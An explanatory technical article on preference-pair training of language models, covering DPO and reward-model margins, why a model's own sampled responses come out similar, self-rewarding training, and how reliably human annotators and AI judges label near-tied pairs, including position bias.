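# What a model learns from comparing two nearly identical responses

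## Preference pairs and the three ways two responses can be close

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it to imitate given responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then train it on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Often the model in training wrote both. Two samples from one model tend to be similar in wording, quality or both, and researchers disagree on whether such close pairs help or harm training. They disagree partly because they use "close" to mean different things.

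### How developers make and use a pair

Suppose a prompt asks how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24. A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield "17 × 24 = 408 pencils" on one try and "17 × 24 = 418 pencils" on the next. A human annotator, a second language model or a program that checks arithmetic then labels the first response, which is correct, as the better one. The two responses and their label form a preference pair. Because the model being trained wrote both responses, the pair is self-generated, or on-policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a working assumption that on-policy data is the best kind for training, but adds that the need for it is not well documented.

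The label usually records less than the annotator knew. Lambert describes annotation forms with five grades, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. An early form from the AI company Anthropic had eight grades and no middle, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to choose a side. Its developers then reduced the grade to a single bit, A or B, before training on it. That bit only ranks the two responses against each other, so both may be wrong and the chosen one merely less wrong.

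Developers also choose which responses to compare. As *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out, generating text is cheap and human labels are expensive, so a developer can sample many responses and label only some of the possible pairs. Five responses give ten pairs, and 32 give 496. A common shortcut is to score every response and keep only the highest and lowest. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains models to write free-form reports, uses a typical version. It samples five reports for each prompt, scores them, and pairs the highest with the lowest, but only if the highest scored at least 4 and the lowest at most 3. This rule removes many close pairs before training begins. For example, a prompt whose five reports all scored 4 or more gives no pair.

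The usual theory of what a label means is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every response y has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, labellers prefer A about 95% of the time. If it is only 0.2 higher, they prefer A about 55% of the time, and if the rewards are equal, 50%.

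Developers can then take two routes. The older one begins by training a reward model on preference pairs to give a response a numerical score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this route before proposing an alternative. A reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimizes −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over pairs in which A is the chosen response, which makes the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The external margin is the difference between the scores that a reward model or a judge gives two responses.

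Then, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model near a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model it started from. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt, compares their scores, and raises the probability of the higher-scoring ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists two alternatives to a reward model: programs that verify an answer and language-model judges that grade against a rubric. It reserves preference reward models for open-ended tasks where no program can check the response.

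### Direct preference optimization and the implicit margin

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In its basic form, it uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO keeps drawing new samples. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) describes this difference.

The derivation is short. Write π(y) for the probability that a model gives to response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. Reinforcement learning in the older route aims for high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a number β sets the weight of that penalty. Mathematically, the model that best meets this aim has the form

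π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But it is the same for A and B, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference of their rewards, in which Z cancels. What remains is the implicit margin:

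m = β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

The margin m is the difference between the rewards that the model being trained assigns to the two responses, computed only from its own probabilities and the reference model's. The DPO loss for a pair with A chosen is −log σ(m). This has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the rewards come from the language model instead of a reward model.

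For the pencil pair, suppose the two models give the answers these natural-log probabilities:

| | "408" (chosen) | "418" (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −6.2 | −5.7 |
| Model in training | −5.4 | −7.9 |
| Change | +0.8 | −2.2 |

With β = 0.1, a common setting, m = 0.1 × (0.8 + 2.2) = 0.3. The probability σ(0.3) is about 0.57 and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, when both models were the same, m was 0 and the loss was log 2, about 0.69. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, implements this computation in four lines of code.

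The implicit margin m measures movement away from the reference model, not the odds themselves. In the example, the reference model was about 1.6 times as likely to write 418 as 408, and the model in training is about 12 times as likely to write 408 as 418, yet m is only 0.3. A model that favoured 408 a thousand to one before training would start with a margin of zero. The margin also doesn't show whether each response became more or less probable. If the log-probability of 408 had fallen by 1.0 and that of 418 by 4.0, m would again be 0.3, even though the right answer would be less probable than before, which is called likelihood displacement.

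DPO is no longer the default for frontier models. In his lecture, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, among those trained with it, but he considers it a way to get a solid model rather than the best one. Close pairs also matter beyond DPO, because they appear in the training data of every reward model trained on comparisons.

### Close in quality, in text or in the model's estimate

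The two responses in the pencil pair are close in wording, since they differ by a single digit, but far apart in correctness, since one answer is right and the other is wrong. Comparing this pair with two others shows how easily responses can be close in one way but not in another.

| Prompt | The two responses | Texts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pencils are in 17 boxes of 24? | "17 × 24 = 408 pencils" and "17 × 24 = 418 pencils" | One digit apart | Far apart |
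| Should the town close its centre to cars? | An essay on clean air and an essay on the shops' trade, equally well argued | Different throughout | Equal |
| When does the library open? | "It opens at nine" and "The library opens at 9 a.m." | Paraphrases | Equal |

Two responses are close in quality when the quality gap between them is small. The quality gap is how much better one response really is by the standard the training is meant to serve. A pair with a small quality gap is a near-tie, however similar or different the texts look. The essays are a near-tie, and so are the two library answers. Essays with many visible differences can still tie because, as *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course explains, a reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty and much else into a single score. One essay's clearer structure can therefore offset the other's better evidence.

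Developers can't observe the quality gap directly, so they rely on the external margin, which is sometimes a bad estimate of it. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show a pair from a public dataset in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one. For the language model they examined, the implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. A developer who sorted the dataset by external margin would have treated this pair as an especially clear case of the wrong answer being better.

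Closeness in text is easier to check. Two responses are near-identical if their texts or their internal representations differ little. A representation here is the list of numbers a model computes from a text in its last layer, before producing an output. The pencil answers are near-identical in both ways. The library answers share fewer words but say the same thing, so their representations should be close.

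A reward model's score for a response depends only on how the model represents that response. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard design, in which the score is a weighted sum of the representation's entries plus a constant. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the external margin can never exceed the distance between the two representations times the length of the weight vector. If a reward model represents 408 and 418 as almost the same point, it will score them almost the same, unless its weights are very large in the direction where the two points differ. The paper gives two example pairs. In one, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected response complies. In the other, both responses are code and the rejected one contains a logical error that ruins it. People can easily rank both pairs, but the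 model represents the two pieces of code as nearly the same.

Two responses can also differ widely in meaning but be close in preference. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) studies collective decision-making over written statements, where researchers often use the distance between sentence embeddings (representations meant to capture meaning) to estimate how far apart people's preferences are. The paper distinguishes similarity in meaning from similarity in preference, and argues that standard embeddings mix preference with irrelevant variation. Such an embedding would place the two essays on the town centre far apart, but that distance would not indicate which one a reader should prefer.

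The implicit margin measures the remaining kind of closeness, which is how close the two responses are in the model's own estimate. It depends on both the pair and the model, so the same pair can be close for one model and wide for another, and it changes during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, interpret it as the pair's difficulty as the model perceives it. At the first update, the margin usually contains no information. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that when the reference model is the checkpoint from which training starts, the implicit margin is zero for every pair, however far apart a grading rubric puts the two responses. To sort pairs by implicit margin, a developer needs a model that has already moved away from its reference.

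If training reached its ideal end point, the implicit margin of each pair would equal the true difference in reward, so responses the model scored as close would also be close in quality. Before that point, the two can differ. Researchers also define a small margin in different ways. Zhang and colleagues keep the sign, so a pair the model misranks by 5 has a margin of -5, which is smaller than the margin of 0 for a pair it cannot separate. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value, so the misranked pair has a margin of 5 and counts as wide.

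Published work uses more than one of these meanings, sometimes within a single study. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) needed pairs of nearly equal quality, which they call tied pairs. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence, scored them with an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one, and took the two non-identical versions with the closest scores, which gave them pairs with a small external margin. They had no such scores for summaries, so they trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset and took the pair with the smallest implicit margin from each prompt, about 14,000 pairs or 15% of the data. These are the pairs that one trained model separated least, and some may have a clear winner that the model had failed to learn. Chen and colleagues also quote the developers of Meta's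 Llama 3, who wrote that for DPO they "discard samples with similar responses". This refers to pairs whose chosen response annotators had not rated clearly better, rather than pairs with similar texts. The Llama 3 rule would therefore keep 408 against 418 and drop the essays.

### The dispute over close pairs

Close pairs may teach a model distinctions that easy pairs do not. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse lessons about format or refusal and nothing about subtle errors of fact. A pair that the model cannot yet separate may lie on the boundary it still has to learn. DPO also appears to favor close pairs, because the size of its update on a pair contains the factor σ(−m), which is 0.5 at a margin m of zero and under 0.05 at a margin of 3. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO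 Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues from this factor that pairs with small implicit margins give stronger updates and more information. However, under the Bradley–Terry formula, labels on near-ties are close to random, and the same textbook cautions that pairs which are too similar make labels noisy and expensive. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) adds that near-tied pairs weaken the signal relative to the noise and pull the model in incompatible directions.

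Both arguments can be right, since one concerns pairs that are close for the model and the other concerns pairs that are close in quality. The pencil pair is close only for the model, which may fail to separate 408 from 418 even though the label is clearly correct. A small implicit margin looks the same whether it comes from the pencil answers or the library answers, and a small external margin may mean that the responses are equally good or that the reward model failed to detect the wrong digit. Developers still have to choose a cut-off on one of these estimates, and experiments that used different estimates have led to conflicting advice. The choice of cut-off can remove most of the dataset. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum rubric margin from one point to five shrank the training set from 148,764 pairs to 1,815.

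## Why a model's own responses come out alike

Two responses from one model tend to be similar because both are sampled from the same probability distribution over texts, and that distribution is often narrow.

### Sampling twice from one distribution

At many points in a response, a language model strongly favours a single token. Suppose its answer to the pencil question has a 90% chance of starting with "17" and a 10% chance of starting with "There". Two samples then start with the same token 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

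Developers often sharpen these probabilities before sampling. The model computes a score for every possible token, and the sampler picks each token with a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. At T = 0.7 the odds in favour of "17" rise from 9:1 to 23:1, and two samples open with the same token 92% of the time. Another setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.8, "17" is the only token in that set, so every sample opens with it. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 to generate preference data for two Cantonese models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes milder settings of 1.0 and 0.95.

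Occasional disagreements add up over a long response. If two responses each make ten independent choices like the one above at T = 1, they agree on all ten only 14% of the time, so two essays from one model are rarely the same word for word. They are more likely to share an outline and the facts (or mistakes) to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Training can narrow the distribution further. One measure of its width is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. Cheng and colleagues saw entropy fall by 82% in one reinforcement learning run and by 54% in a second. They then lowered the learning rate and loosened the limit on how much an update may raise the probability of a rare token, and entropy rose by 28%. The narrowing is common enough to plan for, but it depends on the training settings.

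### How far apart the rewards fall

Two responses from a model are more likely to be close in quality when the model's rewards vary less. If the rewards of its responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, two random draws differ by 1.13s on average, and 14% of pairs differ by less than 0.25s. If a round of training then halves the standard deviation, the same threshold is half of the new standard deviation. For the same prompt, 28% of pairs now fall below it, twice as many as before.

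The shortcut of pairing only the best response with the worst widens the gap, and sampling more responses widens it further:

| Responses sampled | Average gap, best to worst | Same, after training halves s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13s | 0.56s |
| 4 | 2.06s | 1.03s |
| 8 | 2.85s | 1.42s |
| 16 | 3.53s | 1.77s |
| 32 | 4.14s | 2.07s |

The returns diminish quickly. To make up for one halving of s, a developer who used to sample 8 responses would have to sample more than 250. The table also assumes that the scores are exact. If they contain random error as large as the real variation in quality, the best and worst of 8 differ by about 4.0s in score but only 2.0s in quality, because picking the extremes also picks the luckiest and unluckiest errors. (Some developers avoid the very worst response and take one about two standard deviations below the mean.)

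A fixed cut-off makes the effect of a narrower spread in scores much larger. For LLM-jp-4, developers sampled four responses per prompt, had another language model score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and kept the best and worst only if they differed by at least 2 points. If each prompt's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, about half of all prompts would pass this rule. With a standard deviation of half a point, about 2% would.

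The pair counts in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* also support this. From a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the report's smaller model yielded 2,251 pairs at low reasoning effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. The larger model yielded fewer at every level (1,328, 750 and 324). These counts are what one would expect if more careful answers are more often all correct. The evidence is weak because the report doesn't give the number of prompts behind each figure, and the developers also dropped pairs whose responses differed too much in length.

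### Measured similarity

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of responses written by Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by several different models. They measured similarity using sentence embeddings, and also reported the per-token log-probabilities that Mistral 7B gives the responses.

| Source of the pairs | Similarity of chosen and rejected | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected |
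|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −1.140 | −1.927 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −0.268 | −0.271 |

Any two answers to the same question share a topic, so 0.64 is a fair baseline for responses by different writers. In a self-generated pair, the model's log-probabilities correspond to an average token probability of about 76% in both the chosen and the rejected response. In an UltraFeedback pair, the figures are 32% for the chosen response and 15% for the rejected one.

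Shen and colleagues suspected that this similarity makes ranking harder for reward models and causes DPO to produce long, uninformative answers. They changed the DPO loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(m − αβd), where d is the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and α is a positive constant. This gives a pair more weight when the reference model already assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and less when it assigns a lower one. They also added a term to keep the chosen response probable. Llama 3 8B trained this way had a length-corrected score of 46.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline. A rival iterative method scored 38.8% with slightly longer answers. The two methods were level on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

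The remedy treats disagreement between the label and the reference model as a sign of a bad label, but sometimes the label is correct. In the pencil pair, the reference model favoured 418, so this loss would give the correct label slightly less weight.

### When the model also judges its own responses

In each round of self-rewarding training, the model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the improved model starts the next round. The process needs no human labels after the start.

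Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through four such rounds. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every pair on the same scale. The score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the last-layer representations of the two grew steadily more similar. The worst response had improved along with the best. The scale's 5-point maximum may also explain part of the shrinkage, because the judge has little room to separate responses once most of them score near the top.

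The paper argues that this convergence must eventually stop DPO from learning. The update on a pair follows the gradient of the loss:

gradient = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(A) − ∇ log π(B)]

Here ∇ log π(A) is the change in the model's parameters that would raise the log-probability of response A fastest. The factor σ(−m) always lies between 0 and 1, so the size of the update depends on the bracket. Write h(A) and h(B) for the representations of the two responses. The theorem says that

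size of the bracket ≤ C × distance between h(A) and h(B)

The proof treats ∇ log π as a smooth function of the representation. Along the straight line from h(B) to h(A), this function changes by at most C times the length of the line, where C is its maximum rate of change along the line. If the two representations converge while C stays bounded, the bracket goes to zero and so does the update.

The bound is weaker than it sounds because C, though finite for each pair, may be very large. Two responses can therefore be close by any ordinary measure and still produce a sizeable update. The proof also assumes a fixed one-to-one map between texts and representations, whereas training a real model changes the map. In the experiment, learning continued while the gap was shrinking. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score of ordinary self-rewarding rose in every round, from 13.3% after the first to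 19.9% after the fourth.

To keep the two responses apart, Wang and colleagues draw them from different stages of the model's training:

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The best response from the current model becomes the chosen one. The worst response from the original model becomes the rejected one, provided it scores below everything the current model wrote. Otherwise the current model's own worst response fills that place.
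3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of them beats the chosen response, it replaces it.
4. The current model trains on the revised pairs, and the next round begins.

Each round trains two models, so the fair comparison is two of these rounds against four ordinary ones. In that comparison, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 19.9% to 27.9%, and the best Arena-Hard score rose from 9.4 to 14.6. The gains were much smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, from 35.6% to 38.7% on AlpacaEval and from 38.9 to 40.1 on Arena-Hard. Most of the gain came from the old rejected responses, since the 8B model reached 25.7% on AlpacaEval and 13.4 on Arena-Hard with four rounds and no future model.

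These results show that the method works, but they don't establish why, because responses from the original model differ from current ones in quality and style as well as representation. The model's own labels also caused some of the problem. When a separate 13-billion-parameter judge replaced the model's scoring, ordinary self-rewarding reached 13.8 on Arena-Hard, close to the new method's 14.6, although its length-corrected AlpacaEval score improved only to 21.4%.

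In an earlier paper, *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that self-rewarding causes labeling errors by forcing a model to pick a winner between responses of similar quality, and that these errors accumulate over the rounds. They scored responses with implicit rewards because models of about 7 billion parameters judge poorly when prompted to grade. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the researchers checked whether it ranked them the same way as the previous round's model. For Llama 3 under ordinary self-rewarding, the two versions agreed on both the best and the worst response for only 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings.

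Their remedy uses this disagreement as a measure of doubt. They convert the average agreement between the two rankings into a weight from 0 to 1, then train on every pair in both orders. The original label gets that weight and the reversed label gets the remainder. Over two rounds, average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks rose from 80.2% to 83.4% for Llama 3, while ordinary self-rewarding ended at 80.7%. For the weaker Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding fell from 49.4% to 40.1%, and the remedy ended at 50.5%. A fixed weight chosen by hand gave 81.3% for Llama 3 and 50.0% for Llama 2, so much of the protection, at least for Llama 2, comes from softening the labels rather than from calculating the weight. Because the weight is an average over all prompts, the method also treats a near-tie and a clear win the same way.

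### Pairs that only a judge's score separates

Cheng and colleagues ran DPO on two models of different sizes, whose rejected responses were of very different kinds. Each model wrote four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, two of them under an extra instruction to be extremely detailed. A judge model scored the responses, and the team combined its scores with measures of length and language. Even with the extra instruction, the smaller model's plain and detailed versions tied on 25.9% of prompts. The team kept a pair only if the combined scores differed by at least 1.0 and the chosen answer was longer. This left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger, so for each model at least three quarters of the prompts gave no pair.

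Earlier training had taught the smaller model to leave its reasoning section empty, a defect that appeared in 64.5% of its responses. In 88.1% of its pairs, one response contained reasoning and the other didn't, compared with 1.3% of the larger model's pairs. The larger model's rejected responses were ordinary, well-formed answers that had scored lower.

| | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (30B) |
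|---|---|---|
| What separates most pairs | Missing reasoning | The judge's score |
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Implicit reward, chosen | About 95 | About 95 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | −75.9 | +22.6 |
| Size of the gradient | Erratic, often near zero | Steady, about 50 |

The positive reward in the last column means that the larger model became more likely to write its rejected responses after training, probably because they shared so much with the chosen ones that raising the probability of one raised the probability of the other. The smaller model learned its obvious distinction within about 50 steps and learned almost nothing from most batches after that. The larger model's pairs kept producing gradients for the whole run, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that similar responses stop the learning.

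This comparison isn't controlled, because the two runs also differed in model size and batch size. The larger model also didn't have to rely on fine judgements of quality. Its chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and its rejected ones 880, so in many pairs length alone would have been enough to distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one.

### Where samples still differ widely

The normal model of rewards breaks down on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. There the gap is zero or large, and what matters is how often the model succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability p, then N samples include both a right and a wrong answer with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. With five samples, that is 94% for a problem the model solves half the time, 23% at a success rate of 95%, and 5% at 99%. Hard problems with mixed success therefore yield clear pairs, and problems the model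 has mastered yield almost none. (GRPO has the same difficulty, because a group in which every response earns the same reward produces no update from those rewards.)

*Q-Reflector* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics. It trains a model to judge actions in graphical interfaces from screenshots taken before and after each action. The model gave five responses to each of 880 cases at a temperature of 0.8, and the developers paired responses that had the right verdict with responses that had the wrong one, which produced 559 pairs. Each case could supply up to two pairs, so between 32% and 64% of the cases had both right and wrong verdicts. The verdicts in a pair are opposites, but the explanations may differ much less, and a right verdict can rest on a wrong explanation.

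### Why developers use these pairs anyway

A model's own responses are alike because the model assigns them high probability, which also makes them more relevant to its training. Mistral 7B would almost never write the rejected responses in the UltraFeedback pairs that Shen and colleagues measured, so it gains little from learning to avoid them. It gains more from rejected responses it wrote itself, because they show mistakes it actually makes.

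A fixed set of response pairs also becomes less relevant as training goes on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model gradually stops writing anything that resembles those pairs. Online DPO addresses this by generating and scoring new pairs from the current model at every step. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives the same reason for drawing pairs from the current or a recent version of the model.

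The experiments so far favour self-generated pairs, with some reservations. Shen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback prompts, first with the dataset's responses and then with the model's own, and used the same reward model to rank both. Using the model's own responses raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 16.4% to 25.2%. But its answers also became 35% longer, and after correction for length, the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%. More frequent rounds with fresh responses improved performance further and lengthened the answers again.

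Wang and colleagues also tested a method that guarantees a difference between the two responses by always choosing the dataset's answer and rejecting the model's own lowest-scoring one. Its best AlpacaEval win rate was 7.2%, barely above the model's 6.0% before preference training. Ordinary self-rewarding, which takes both responses from the model, reached 19.7% despite their similarity. The dataset's answers may have been too weak to learn much from.

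## How reliably people and AI judges label close pairs

A developer who pairs two of a model's own responses still needs a person, an AI judge or a reward model to decide which is better. Labels from all three become less reliable as the quality gap shrinks. It matters a great deal for training whether the errors are random or consistently favor the same kind of response, because a model can learn a consistent bias.

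### How many votes a small gap needs

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one labeller prefers the better response. We can use that probability to calculate how often a majority of three labellers prefers the better response, and how many votes are needed to identify it with 95% confidence (so that the vote share differs from 50% by more than the margin of error).

| Difference in reward | One labeller is right | A majority of three is right | Votes to settle the order |
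|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 54% | About 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | About 64 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | About 18 |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | About 7 |

At a gap of 0.1, three labels are hardly better than one. These figures assume that the votes are independent and influenced only by quality, which is often false for AI judges.

### Human labels, from clear wins to near-ties

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, breaks down the accuracy of two reward models by how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response:

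| Annotators' grade | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of about 0.2 corresponds to an accuracy of 54.7%. The table doesn't separate the reward models' mistakes from the annotators', but people also agreed less on similar responses, according to the report. Close pairs were also common. More than half of the safety test pairs must have fallen into the bottom two grades for the safety model's overall accuracy to be 64.5%.

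Even one person's weak preferences are unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance with so few cases, and some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

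Larger datasets have several labels per pair. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to grade each pair on a six-step scale without a tie. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements most. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those labels were still far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, whose average grade rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. The final figure therefore excludes many close pairs.

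Keeping only the three most similar labels can also make a tie look like agreement. Suppose two responses are equally good, and five annotators each pick one at random as "slightly better". At least three must pick the same response, so the three labels kept are identical and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous preference. With only three annotators, all three would agree a quarter of the time. In the same dataset, when annotators had rated two responses as equally helpful on a five-point scale, a direct comparison still gave a consistent winner in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that direct comparison picks up finer differences. It probably does, but random choices would also have produced some of these winners.

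The grades also depend on who gives them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar procedure to 40,476 pairs and reached a kappa of 0.89. Annotators from one company mostly called one response "better", while annotators from a second company, who labelled multilingual prompts, more often gave grades close to a tie. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that both responses were good, or the second company's annotators may have been more cautious. If they were more cautious, "slightly better" means different things in different parts of the dataset.

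### Disagreement that isn't error

An evenly split vote can mean that nobody sees much difference. It can also mean that two groups feel strongly in opposite directions.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

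The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find the cause. A pair could have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Annotators who disagree about this pair haven't necessarily made a mistake, and collecting more votes would only show which preference is more common. Whether the pair is a near-tie depends on the standard that training is meant to serve, because each user may strongly prefer one response even if those preferences nearly cancel out on average.

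*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports evidence of the same problem in AI judges. The researchers gave a language model the question, both answers and stored facts about the user, and asked which answer the user would prefer. It was right 59.6% of the time, even though the test contained only pairs on which the user had a strong preference.

### When position decides

AI judges have an additional weakness, position bias, which is a tendency to favour the response in a particular place in the prompt. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates it from the judge's view of the content by asking for each verdict twice, with the responses in both orders. Verdicts run from +2 (the response in the first slot is much better) to −2 (the response in the second slot is much better). If q is the judge's preference for response A on its content and b is its preference for the first slot, then

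verdict with A first = q + b

verdict with A second = −q + b

Half the difference between the verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. If q is larger than b in size, the same response wins in both orders. If q is smaller, the same slot wins in both orders, and the content makes no difference to the outcome. A fixed slot bias therefore does most of its damage on pairs that the judge can barely separate. Of the three judges tested this way, slot bias dominated one and was small in the other two. (The method treats the five grades as evenly spaced, which they may not be.)

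*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured position bias by sampling GPT-3.5 twice on each question and showing both answers to several AI judges. Most favoured the answer shown first. The judges did call two identical answers a tie, but they failed to recognize near matches. The paper also reports about 80% agreement between AI judges and people. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that this figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. With those included, agreement falls to about 60%.

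Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, studied how position bias varies with the quality gap between responses, using 15 judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. Verdicts depended much more on the order of the responses when the gap was smaller, while the length of the responses had little effect. Repeating the same prompts gave stable answers, so the bias wasn't random variation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats their conclusion that position bias is worst on close pairs.

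But part of that relationship follows from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They used the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted every verdict that changed with the order as half a win. If all of a judge's verdicts on a model changed with the order, the win rate would be exactly 50% and the measured gap would be zero, however good or bad the model was.

A test with known right answers avoids this problem. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is verifiably correct. When the verdict stayed the same after the two responses were swapped, four judges chose the correct response in 60% to 69% of pairs. When the verdict changed, they chose correctly in 47% to 51%, no better than a coin toss. The responses in these pairs are far apart in quality, like 408 and 418 in the pencil example, but the judges couldn't tell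 which was better and chose by position.

More capable judges change their verdicts less often:

- In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.
- In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the rate was 32% for a small Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% for the much stronger MiniMax models.
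- Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first response's win rate over both orders differed from 50% by anything from 0.2 to 19 percentage points.

A win rate near 50% doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Which position a judge will favour is hard to predict. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But on a set of text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), position affected its verdict on 329 pairs, and it picked the second response in both orders for 273 of them and the first in both orders for 27. A correction measured on one task may therefore make verdicts worse on another.

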